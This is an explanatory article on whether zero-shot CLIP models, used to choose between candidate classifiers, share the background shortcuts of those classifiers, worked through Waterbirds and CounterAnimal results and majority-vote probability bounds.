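# Shared shortcuts between foundation-model selectors and the classifiers they judge

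## What is a foundation-model selector, and what is a shortcut?

A foundation model is a large model that its developers train once on broad data and that other people then reuse for many tasks. A foundation-model selector is a foundation model whose answers are used to choose which of several trained classifiers to keep. A classifier here is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, and the selector is given a description, in words, of the concept the classifier should have learned. Selectors are used because training data often don't determine what a classifier has learned. This becomes a problem when the selector makes the same mistake as one of the classifiers.

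Suppose a classifier is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. It could label every training photograph correctly by looking at the bird or by looking only at the background. The labels can't show which it is using, and neither can new photographs from the same source, because the waterbirds there will also be on water. A classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background will give different answers only on photographs that break this pattern, such as one of a duck in a forest.

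The bird is the *intended concept*, what the designers wanted the classifier to recognise. The background is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. Much of the literature calls this a "spurious feature". *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a spurious feature as one that predicts the true label on the training distribution and fails when the distribution shifts. The bird classifier and the background classifier are *candidate classifiers*, which fit the training data equally well but may have learned different concepts. The duck in the wood is a *conflict image*, because the object and the shortcut point to different labels. The *disagreement set* consists of the unlabelled images on which the candidates give different answers.

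If one candidate classifies birds perfectly and the other classifies backgrounds perfectly, the disagreement set contains exactly the conflict images. Real candidates make mistakes, so they can also disagree on other images. For example, a bird classifier that misclassifies a sparrow in a forest will disagree with the background classifier, even though the bird and background don't conflict.

Shortcuts also occur in datasets that weren't designed to contain them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, which makes it less accurate on the untreated patients it was meant to help.

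According to *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), ordinary gradient-based training has a simplicity bias. Among such concepts, it tends to settle on the simplest feature that works, which in images is often texture or background. In one of the paper's experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits whose colour and shape predicted the label equally well scored only 12.3% on digits with random colours. Guessing among the ten digits would give 10%.

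### The Waterbirds dataset

The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which supplies an outline of each bird, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

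In the original training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background and 5% on the other. The test set splits each kind evenly between the two backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *ExMap* (2024) list the same sizes for the four resulting groups. The last two columns of the table show what a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier would predict.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Bird classifier | Background classifier |
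|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | landbird | landbird |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | landbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | waterbird | landbird |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | waterbird | waterbird |

So 2,897 of the 5,794 test images, exactly half, are conflict images, and landbirds on water make up 78% of those.

Sagawa and colleagues weight average accuracy by the group sizes in the training data, so a pure background classifier would score 95% while getting every conflict image wrong. They therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and background the model handles worst, which would be zero for the background classifier. A standard network that they trained to convergence averaged 97.3% and reached 60.0% on its worst group. A network trained for a single pass through the data averaged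 93.8% and reached 6.7% on its worst group, close to what a pure background classifier would score.

The original training set contains 240 exceptions that a method can learn from. Lee and colleagues deleted them to create a harder version, in which every waterbird is on water, and called it Waterbirds-CC, for "complete correlation". The benchmark is still in use. *AIM* (2025), a paper on a method for training image classifiers, includes both a 95% and a 100% version.

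### Where the candidates come from

Without the exceptions, training a single network will probably produce the wrong classifier because of the simplicity bias. Training several networks independently does not help much, because they all have the same bias. Two methods from 2022 address this by training classifiers to agree on the labelled images and differ on unlabelled ones.

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. One network extracts features from the image, and two or more small output layers, or heads, each turn those features into a prediction. The training objective has three parts. Each head must predict the training labels. Each pair of heads must make nearly statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled images, which the method enforces by minimising their mutual information (a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other). An optional term keeps any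 head from giving every unlabelled image the same label. Lee and colleagues chose independence over opposition because a head that always gave the reverse of another head's answer on the unlabelled images would disagree with it completely while relying on exactly the same features.

Pagliardini and colleagues train whole models one after another, in a method called D-BAT. The first model learns in the ordinary way. The second must also fit the training labels, but it pays a penalty on each unlabelled image $x$ for agreeing with the first:

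$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

Here $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to class $y$ on that image. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the two models would give opposite answers if each drew its answer independently, so the penalty is zero when the answers are certain to differ and grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified case with two binary features that predict the label equally well. If the first model uses only one feature, and the unlabelled data evenly cover the combinations missing from the training data, the second model learns to use only the other. In the bird example, a model that must fit the training labels and also contradict a background classifier on ducks in woods has to rely on the duck.

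That argument depends heavily on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues measured how much by varying the share of unlabelled images on which the shortcut still gives the right label. D-BAT did best when that share was zero, so that every unlabelled image was a conflict image. DivDis did best at one half, which is also the share in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. Away from its best setting, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. A pair of candidates may therefore contain no good bird classifier, in which case no method of choosing between them can yield one.

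If the pair does include one, something still has to pick it out, and by construction the training labels cannot. Lee and colleagues offer three ways to do this. A person can label the images on which the heads differ most, label a random sample, or inspect heat maps of the image regions behind each head's predictions to see which head uses the right ones. The first way needs few labels. With 16, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks, and in some of the experiments one label was enough. But all three ways need a person or existing annotations to identify the bird or its location. Benoit and colleagues wanted to study only how candidates arise, so they assumed an oracle that always chooses the best one. A foundation-model selector is a proposed replacement for the oracle that needs no human labels.

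### How CLIP classifies an image

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), introduced CLIP, the usual example of such a model. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length. It compares the two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them widens.

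Training used 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. At each step the model receives a batch of $N$ image-text pairs ($N$ was 32,768) and computes the similarity $s_{jk}$ between every image $j$ and every text $k$. Training pushes up the $N$ similarities of true pairs and pushes down the $N^2-N$ similarities of false ones. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

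The first term rewards finding the right text for each image among all the texts in the batch, and the second rewards finding the right image for each text. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near-misses from matches. This is called contrastive training because the model only has to tell the matching caption from the others, not produce one.

The same machinery then classifies images without further training, which is *zero-shot classification*. Write a description $t_y$ for each class $y$, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". Encode the descriptions and the image $x$. The predicted class is the one whose description lies closest:

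$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{y}\ \cos\big(\text{image}(x),\ \text{text}(t_y)\big)$$

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of images correctly this way, matching an early network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Wording the prompt as "a photo of a ..." instead of using the bare class name added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5.

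Radford and colleagues also give a reason why words could help where labels fail. A classifier that learns from examples has to infer the concept, and because a single image contains many concepts, many hypotheses fit the same few examples. A description specifies the concept directly. They used this to explain why zero-shot CLIP did as well as a classifier trained on four labelled examples per class, but it also applies to the birds. Four thousand photographs of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are consistent with the label meaning either the bird or the water. The word "waterbird" resolves this ambiguity, provided that the model has tied the word to the bird.

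### From classifier to selector

Making CLIP into a selector takes little more than counting:

1. Run both candidates on a pool of unlabelled images and keep the images on which they differ. This is the disagreement set, $U$.
2. Have CLIP label each image in $U$ from the two class descriptions.
3. Count how often CLIP's label matches each candidate's, and keep the candidate with more matches.

With two classes, exactly one candidate matches CLIP on each image, so the procedure is a majority vote. (With more classes CLIP may match neither.) The *agreement rate*, $q$, is the share of $U$ on which the selector sides with the candidate that learned the intended concept:

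$$q=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{CLIP}(x)=h_{\text{bird}}(x)\big]$$

The vote goes to the bird classifier when $q$ is above one half and to the background classifier when it is below.

The person running the procedure does not observe $q$. They might see that CLIP agreed with candidate A on 70% of the images and with candidate B on 30%, but they do not know which candidate is the bird classifier. Even when the vote is lopsided, they cannot tell from it whether CLIP favored the right one.

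CLIP is used to choose between the candidates rather than to classify the birds itself because choosing requires much less accuracy. A selector that labels two-thirds of conflict images correctly would make a poor bird classifier, but over a few thousand images it would still pick the better candidate, which may be far more accurate than CLIP. *CLIPCleaner* (2024) uses CLIP for a related task, selecting training examples from a dataset with many wrong labels. It bases the selection on CLIP's zero-shot predictions, which it uses to estimate how probable each label is for its image.

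### The worry, in three parts

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 35.2% for CLIP on Waterbirds, which suggests that CLIP may itself classify birds by their background. If so, it would label conflict images by background, agree with the background classifier, and reject the candidate that had learned to recognize the birds.

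That worry bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the selector has shortcuts. Tests on the selector alone can settle this, and some have already shown that CLIP has them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a CLIP model recognised baby pacifiers partly by the baby, and did worse when there was no baby in the image.

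A selector can have shortcuts without having the *same* ones as the candidates. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond men are rare, so gender predicts hair colour. The standard networks of Sagawa and colleagues were only 41.1% accurate on their worst group, but Yang and colleagues report that CLIP-style models had not learned that correlation. A selector that relies on babies to detect pacifiers could therefore still identify hair colour without relying on gender. Shortcuts that the candidates lack will reduce the selector's accuracy somewhat, but they won't systematically bias it toward the wrong candidate.

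The last claim is that the shared shortcut is strong enough to reverse the choice. The background can influence a selector without reversing its choice, because the majority vote is still correct if the selector labels most conflict images by the bird. Even a low worst-group score is not enough to predict the choice, which also depends on which group is worst and how accurate the selector is on the other. Suppose that the candidates are perfect bird and background classifiers, that the 2,897 conflict images of the Waterbirds test set form the disagreement set, and that a selector gets 35% right in its worst group. If that group is the 642 waterbirds on land, the selector still makes the right choice as long as it labels at least about 55% of the landbirds on water correctly. If the worst group is the 2,255 landbirds on water, it chooses the background classifier even with a perfect score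 on the waterbirds.

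## How accurate must a selector be to choose the right classifier?

A selector needs an agreement rate, $q$, of just over one half to choose the bird classifier. Even a selector that relies on backgrounds can reach that rate. But if $q$ is below one half, the selector becomes more certain to choose the wrong classifier as it votes on more images.

### The one-half threshold

If the selector votes on every image in the disagreement set, $q$ alone settles the result. Chance comes in when someone uses a sample, or wants to know how the vote would go on new images. Suppose they draw $n$ images independently and the selector sides with the bird classifier on each with probability $q$. The number of votes for the bird classifier, $K$, then has a binomial distribution:

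$$P(\text{right choice})=P(K>n/2)=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$$

This is Condorcet's jury theorem. A larger jury's majority verdict is more likely to be right if each juror is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. With $q=0.55$, a vote over 101 images is right about 84% of the time and a vote over 1,001 images 99.9% of the time. With $q=0.45$, the figures are 16% and less than 0.1%.

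Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, gives the speed at which this happens. If each vote is worth 0 or 1 and has mean $q$, the chance that the average of $n$ votes exceeds $q$ by at least $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. When $q$ is below one half, the bird classifier can win or tie only if the average exceeds $q$ by at least $\tfrac12-q$. So

$$P(\text{wrong choice})\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\big(-2n(\tfrac12-q)^2\big)$$

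When $q$ is above one half, the same argument in reverse limits the chance of a wrong choice or a tie to $\exp(-2n(q-\tfrac12)^2)$.

With 100 images and $q=0.352$, the exponent is $-2\times100\times0.148^2\approx-4.38$, so the selector picks the background classifier with probability at least 0.987 (the exact binomial figure is 0.998). If $q=0.80$ instead, the exponent is $-18$, and the chance of a wrong choice is less than one in 65 million.

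Values of $q$ close to one half require far more images, because the number grows with the inverse square of the distance from that threshold. The bound requires 26 images to guarantee a risk below 1% at $q=0.80$, 922 at $q=0.55$ and about 23,000 at $q=0.51$.

### Estimating q from published accuracies

The value 0.352 is CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, as Păduraru and colleagues report it, and that is not the same thing as $q$. Write $a$ for the selector's accuracy on the 2,255 landbirds on water and $b$ for its accuracy on the 642 waterbirds on land. With perfect candidates,

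$$q=\frac{2255\,a+642\,b}{2897}\approx0.78\,a+0.22\,b$$

Neither $a$ nor $b$ can be lower than the worst-group accuracy, so $q$ can't be either. It can be much higher.

The same CLIP model averaged 84.2%, but what this implies about $q$ depends on how the average was weighted. If it is the share of the 5,794 test images that CLIP labelled correctly, CLIP made about 915 mistakes. Even if all of them were on conflict images, $q$ would be at least 0.68 and the selector would choose the bird classifier. If the average instead uses training-set weights, as Sagawa and colleagues' averages do, conflict images count for only 5% of it, and $q$ could be anywhere from 0.352 to 0.856. The upper end requires waterbirds on land to be the worst group. If landbirds on water are the worst group, $q$ can't exceed 0.496.

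The average here can't be a plain mean of the four group accuracies, because with one group at 35.2%, that mean could be at most 83.8%, even if the other three were perfect. A paper's label for its average doesn't always show how it was calculated. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports "average group accuracy" of 90.41% and 92.89%, with worst-group accuracies of 35.67% and 36.14%. Neither average can be a plain mean over groups, because both exceed the maximum of about 84%.

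### Working out the vote from all four groups

Three papers report accuracy for every group, which is enough to calculate $q$ directly. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 70.1% of waterbirds on land and 90.5% of landbirds on water. Yang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, one with a convolutional image encoder (ResNet-50) and one with a larger vision transformer (ViT-L/14) that takes images 336 pixels wide. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), Peng, Xie and colleagues tested four sizes of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, all trained on the same set of over 2.3 billion image-text pairs.

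The table applies the formula to their results. The "equal mix" column gives what $q$ would be if the two conflict groups were the same size.

| Selector | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | $q$, test-set mix | $q$, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (Ranasinghe and colleagues) | 90.5% | 70.1% | 0.860 | 0.803 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels (Yang and colleagues) | 90.2% | 34.0% | 0.777 | 0.621 |
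| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (Peng and colleagues) | 71.7% | 41.3% | 0.649 | 0.565 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (Peng and colleagues) | 63.8% | 50.9% | 0.610 | 0.574 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (Peng and colleagues) | 52.5% | 71.0% | 0.566 | 0.618 |
| OpenAI ResNet-50 (Yang and colleagues) | 44.9% | 59.0% | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (Peng and colleagues) | 34.6% | 59.0% | 0.400 | 0.468 |

On the test-set mix, five of the seven selectors would choose the bird classifier and two would choose the background classifier. All seven rely on the background to some degree, since each labels both kinds of bird less accurately on the wrong background than on the right one.

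A selector can have higher average and worst-group accuracy than another and still choose the wrong classifier. Of the two OpenAI models that Yang and colleagues tested, the ResNet-50 has the higher average accuracy (90.8% against 88.5%, weighted by training-group size) and the higher worst-group accuracy (44.9% against 34.0%). Yet it would pick the wrong classifier, while the transformer would pick the right one. This is because the ResNet-50 does worst on the group that supplies 78% of the votes, whereas the transformer does worst on the small group of waterbirds on land.

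The transformer's success is less impressive than it looks, though. It labelled only 55.6% of waterbirds correctly even when they were on water, so its trouble with waterbirds comes largely from a general tendency to answer "landbird". That tendency helps its score on this test set, where a selector that answered "landbird" for every image would have $q=2255/2897=0.778$, almost exactly the same as the transformer.

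Under an equal mix, the constant answer scores exactly one half, so any higher score reflects real information about the bird. Someone running the vote can get this balance without labels by splitting the disagreement set into the images that candidate A classifies as waterbirds and B as landbirds, and those with the reverse answers. They then compute the selector's agreement with A in each part and average the two shares. With perfect candidates, these parts are exactly the two conflict groups. The ResNet-50 would then narrowly choose the bird classifier, with a $q$ of 0.520, while OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 would still choose the background classifier.

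Changing the pool of images can also turn a right choice into a wrong one. If waterbirds on land made up more than about 71% of the disagreement set, the OpenAI transformer and OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 would both switch to the background classifier. The ResNet-50 shifts the opposite way and chooses correctly once waterbirds on land exceed about 36%. The mix makes no difference to the winner only when $a$ and $b$ are on the same side of one half, as they are for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

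A worst-group accuracy above 50% therefore guarantees that the selector chooses correctly for every possible mix of the two conflict groups, given perfect candidates. A small change in the wording of the prompts can decide whether a model meets this condition. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) tried four sets of prompts on one CLIP classifier. "A photo of a", followed by the class name, gave a worst-group accuracy of 50.3%. Adding the names of the backgrounds raised it to 53.7%, and adding keywords that their method had identified as sources of bias, such as "ocean", raised it to 61.7%. Adding keywords that the method had scored as unrelated to the bias, such as "bird", lowered it to 45.4%, which is too low for the guarantee. Păduraru and colleagues similarly raised their worst-group accuracy from 35.2% to 50.3% by naming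 shortcuts in the prompts.

Prompts may also explain why Ranasinghe and colleagues have the best result in the table. Their non-standard procedure uses long lists of species names, such as "Laysan Albatross", instead of "waterbird" and "landbird", and sets aside the parts of the image that look most like background. Their results also varied substantially with the prompts. A selector given only the two class names could do much worse than 0.860.

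Accuracy also varies with how the images are constructed. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, rebuilt Waterbirds without the background photographs that already contained birds, because a second bird can make the label wrong. CLIP scored 50.7% on the worst group in their version. That guarantees a $q$ above one half, but it may be only slightly above. If $q$ were 0.507, a vote over 101 new images would choose the right classifier about 56% of the time, and it would take roughly 28,000 images to reduce the risk of a wrong choice to 1%.

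### What the simple model leaves out

These calculations assume perfect candidates. Suppose instead that the bird classifier mislabels a share $e$ of the birds, equally often on both kinds of background and independently of the selector's mistakes, while the background classifier remains perfect at backgrounds. Each conflict image that the bird classifier gets wrong leaves the disagreement set. Each ordinary image that it gets wrong enters the set, and there the background classifier has the correct label. Half the Waterbirds test images are conflict images, so

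$$q=(1-e)\,c+e\,(1-m)$$

where $c$ is the selector's accuracy on conflict images and $m$ its accuracy on the others. Since $m$ is usually high, the selector notices nearly all the bird classifier's mistakes on ordinary images and votes against it there.

For OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, $c$ is 0.566 and $m$ is 0.947. Its vote goes to the background classifier once the bird classifier's error rate exceeds about 13%. That rate is not unusually high for a classifier whose training data contained no exceptions. The classifier that Lee and colleagues selected with 16 human labels still misclassified 17.6% of its worst group.

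The binomial formula also assumes that votes are independent, but images often come in clusters. Waterbirds contains many photographs of each species, and a selector that mislabels one Western gull will probably mislabel others. For clusters of $k$ images whose votes have correlation $\rho$ within each cluster, $n$ images carry about as much information as $n/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten photographs from each of ten places carry about as much information as 18 independent photographs. Correlation leaves the one-half threshold unchanged but makes the result less certain on both sides of it. At $q=0.352$, the chance of a wrong choice falls from 0.998 to roughly 0.9.

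Weighting each vote by the selector's confidence does move the threshold. It might seem an obvious improvement, since it discounts images on which the selector is nearly guessing. But the bird classifier now wins only if

$$q\,w_{\text{bird}}>(1-q)\,w_{\text{background}}$$

where the two weights are the selector's average confidence when it sides with each candidate. With $q=0.566$, the choice reverses if the selector is about 1.3 times as confident when it sides with the background classifier.

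Such a difference is plausible for CLIP. Peng and colleagues break its score for a class into contributions from the object, the background, their interaction and a remainder. For an unfamiliar pairing of object and background, they approximate the margin in favour of the correct class as how strongly the object favours that class minus how strongly the background favours the wrong one. A majority vote counts how often this margin is positive, while a vote weighted by the margin also counts its size. In the weighted vote, a minority of images with very typical water or forest scenes can therefore outweigh a majority in which the bird's effect is only slightly stronger than the background's.

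With more than two classes, the selector can disagree with both candidates, so the threshold is no longer one half. Let $q_1$ be the share of images on which it agrees with the intended candidate and $q_2$ the share on which it agrees with the other. The intended candidate wins when $q_1>q_2$, and the probability that it fails to win on a sample of $n$ images is then at most $\exp(-n(q_1-q_2)^2/2)$. Ranasinghe and colleagues also trained their own CLIP model and tested it on a three-way version of Waterbirds with "background" as the third class. It was right on 48.1% of waterbirds on land and 38.8% of landbirds on water, which gives $q_1=0.41$. As a selector, it would choose the background classifier if all its mistakes were the opposite kind of bird, but the bird classifier if more than about 18% of its answers were "background".

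### Why a large margin does not show that the choice is right

On the Waterbirds conflict images, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 would favour the bird classifier by 61.0% to 39.0%, while its ViT-B/32 would favour the background classifier by 60.0% to 40.0%. The two models were trained on the same data, and their designs differ mainly in the size of the patches they divide an image into. Someone who knew the candidates only as A and B would see almost the same margin from both models.

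Counting votes on more images doesn't show which classifier is the bird classifier. A significance test on a 60–40 split can establish that $q$ is not one half, but the expected votes are the same whether $q$ is 0.6 and A is the bird classifier or $q$ is 0.4 and B is. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence of whether $q$ is above or below one half, such as the selector's accuracy on conflict images that a person has labelled.

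Without that evidence, the chance that the winner is right depends on what one believed about the selector beforehand. Let $f(q)$ be the prior probability density over its agreement rate, and suppose that A and B were equally likely to be the bird classifier. After a large vote with a winning share of $\tfrac12+d$,

$$P(\text{winner is right})=\frac{f(\tfrac12+d)}{f(\tfrac12+d)+f(\tfrac12-d)}$$

A larger margin is reassuring only if a high $q$ is more common than one equally far below 0.5, and by a ratio that grows with the distance from 0.5. If two-thirds of comparable selectors had a $q$ of 0.65 and the rest had a $q$ of 0.35, a vote split 65% to 35% would have a two-thirds chance of being right, whether it covered a hundred images or a hundred thousand.

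## Does CLIP rely on image backgrounds?

CLIP does rely on image backgrounds, but estimates of how much vary widely with the test. All seven CLIP models compared on Waterbirds were less accurate when a bird appeared on the wrong background. But Waterbirds images are composites, and CLIP might treat a bird pasted onto a forest differently from a bird photographed in one. On CounterAnimal, the best-known test that uses real photographs, CLIP models lose between 9 and 30 percentage points of accuracy when animals appear in less usual surroundings. Later work suggests that the background causes only part of that loss.

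### Why CLIP first looked robust

CLIP initially had a reputation for resisting shortcuts because it did much better than classifiers trained on ImageNet on unusual or altered versions of ImageNet's photographs. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that these tests couldn't establish that CLIP resists shortcuts, because they mainly targeted the failures of ImageNet models.

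Suppose ImageNet mostly shows a certain breed of dog indoors, and someone builds a test from photographs of the breed outdoors. A classifier that learned the indoor shortcut from ImageNet will do badly. A model trained on web images may do well because its training data linked the breed to something else, such as snow, and the test has no photographs that break that link. Its high score shows that it lacks the ImageNet model's shortcut, but it could still have others. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that CLIP's training data contained some of the test sets, in which case CLIP had already seen those photographs.

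### Building CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues therefore based a test on CLIP's own failures. They took animal names from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They checked the photographs by hand and removed any with a wrong label, damaged pixels, several kinds of object, or an animal that was mostly hidden or too small in the frame. They then labelled the remaining photographs by background, using 14 labels such as snow, grass, water, sky and human, and left out those that were hard to label.

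To find backgrounds that mattered, they measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each combination of animal and background. The model was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned web images. They used the prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name, and allowed all 1,000 ImageNet classes as answers. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the "hard" group. The dataset has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

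These are some of that model's results:

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.62% | grass | 70.91% |
| Black swan | water | 93.63% | earth | 68.87% |
| Flamingo | water | 79.70% | sky | 55.45% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.76% | tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.92% | hand | 17.02% |

Over all 45 animals, its accuracy fell from 67.13% to 36.95%. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was not used to choose the photographs, fell from 85.38% to 70.28%. All 21 CLIP models in the main comparison did worse on the hard photographs. Larger CLIP models and those trained on more carefully filtered data generally lost less accuracy, and so did classifiers trained on ImageNet.

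Two multimodal language models built on CLIP's image encoder also did worse on the hard photographs. MiniGPT-4 fell from 47.99% to 39.73% and LLaVA-1.5 from 40.06% to 30.09%. Both chose among 20 easily confused classes instead of 1,000. Comparing these drops with CLIP's, which look larger, is unreliable because the accuracies that Wang and colleagues list as CLIP's 20-way results are identical, to two decimal places, to its 1,000-way results.

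The way Wang and colleagues chose the photographs probably exaggerates the drops. The groups average 159 easy and 132 hard photographs per animal. If the model gets an animal right half the time, the difference in accuracy between two backgrounds has a standard error of nearly six points with groups of this size. A difference above five points would arise about 40% of the time even if the background had no effect, and comparing more than two backgrounds makes such a difference even more likely. Testing other models on the same photographs only partly solves this, because a photograph that is hard for one model for an incidental reason, such as an odd pose, is often hard for others too.

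Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, dealt with a similar problem by using new photographs. Li used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the most damaging pairing of eight kinds of object with eight backgrounds, then tested it on the other half. On the photographs used for the search, accuracy was 7.4 points lower with this pairing than with random pairings. But after allowing for the search, Li found the estimate too uncertain to count as evidence that the effect carried over to other classifiers. On new photographs the drop was 6.6 points, which met Li's criterion. CounterAnimal's published results use the same photographs for the search and the test. Chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point drop in a model that wasn't used to choose the photographs, but the drop could well be smaller on new ones.

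Researchers still use the dataset. For example, *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses the dataset's background labels as ground truth for testing methods that delete a concept from a model's representation of an image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels overlap, and the list includes both "ground" and "earth".

### What CounterAnimal implies for a selector

A selector choosing between two classifiers usually has two possible answers, whereas CounterAnimal allows 1,000. Write $s_k(x)$ for the similarity between photograph $x$ and the description of class $k$. CLIP gets a photograph of class $y$ right in the 1,000-way test only if

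$$s_y(x)>s_k(x)\quad\text{for all 999 other classes } k$$

A two-way selector needs the correct description to beat only one rival. If CLIP labels a photograph correctly among 1,000 classes, it would also do so between the correct class and any one of the others, given the same wording. CounterAnimal's accuracies are therefore lower bounds on two-way accuracy, and they can't be used as the agreement rate $q$.

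For example, suppose that the training data for two candidate classifiers showed polar bears only on snow and brown bears only on grass. Photographs of polar bears on grass would then be conflict images. If a selector used the CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used to build the dataset, and chose only between the two bears, it would label at least 70.91% of these images correctly. The figure would be exactly 70.91% if CLIP scored the brown bear description above the polar bear description for all the remaining photographs. It could be close to 100% if CLIP had mistaken those bears for dogs or other animals, because the selector could not give those answers.

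This makes CounterAnimal more encouraging for selectors than its accuracy drops suggest. On all the hard photographs together, 16 of the 21 CLIP models score above 50%. Given a choice between the right animal and any one other ImageNet class, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 would pick the right animal on at least 70% of them. For particular animals, though, the minimum can be too low to be informative. For the model used to build the dataset, two-way accuracy could be anywhere from 41.84% to 100% on vultures in trees, and from 17.02% to 100% on dung beetles on hands.

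The minimum also holds only for the class names that Wang and colleagues used, and broader categories can be much harder. A ViT-B/32 trained on the larger LAION-2B collection picks the right name out of 1,000 for 48.74% of the hard photographs, while guessing would score 0.1%. Peng and colleagues tested a model of the same design and training set on Waterbirds, with only "landbird" and "waterbird" to choose from. It chose the label that matched the background on most of the images where bird and background conflict, which puts its accuracy on them below the 50% expected from guessing.

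*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adapts CounterAnimal into a task closer to a selector's. It pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and its training photographs show each animal in only one setting, for example one in snow and the other in grass. The test set swaps the settings and adds some held-out photographs with the original settings. The paper uses these splits to test classifiers trained on an image encoder's output, but the swapped photographs are conflict images, so CLIP's zero-shot answers on them would measure $q$ directly.

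### Removing the background

The background may not be the reason CLIP is less accurate on the hard photographs. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is usually perched with them folded. If CLIP recognises vultures more easily when their wings are spread, it will be less accurate on the tree photographs even if it ignores the background.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the background. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph, chose one outline, and replaced everything outside it with grey. They then cropped the picture to a square around the object, enlarged it to full size and gave it to CLIP. If the background caused the whole gap between the easy and hard groups, removing it should close the gap.

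For CLIP's ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. It stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. Both datasets are filtered collections of web images. The gap remained above five points for every model tested. Rubinstein and colleagues infer that the hard photographs may be 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than their backgrounds.

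They also report that the gap for AlphaCLIP, a modified CLIP, fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background, along with the outline as an extra input showing where to focus.

The way Rubinstein and colleagues chose the outline could have affected the 8.5-point figure. The segmentation model returns several outlines, and they kept the one that gave the correct class the highest probability. For a polar bear, this might occasionally be a patch of snow, so the background would still help somewhat in the easy group. This probably happened rarely, since the rule chose something other than the bird five times in a sample of 100 Waterbirds images. On CounterAnimal, a rule that didn't use the correct label left a very similar gap of 8.8 points.

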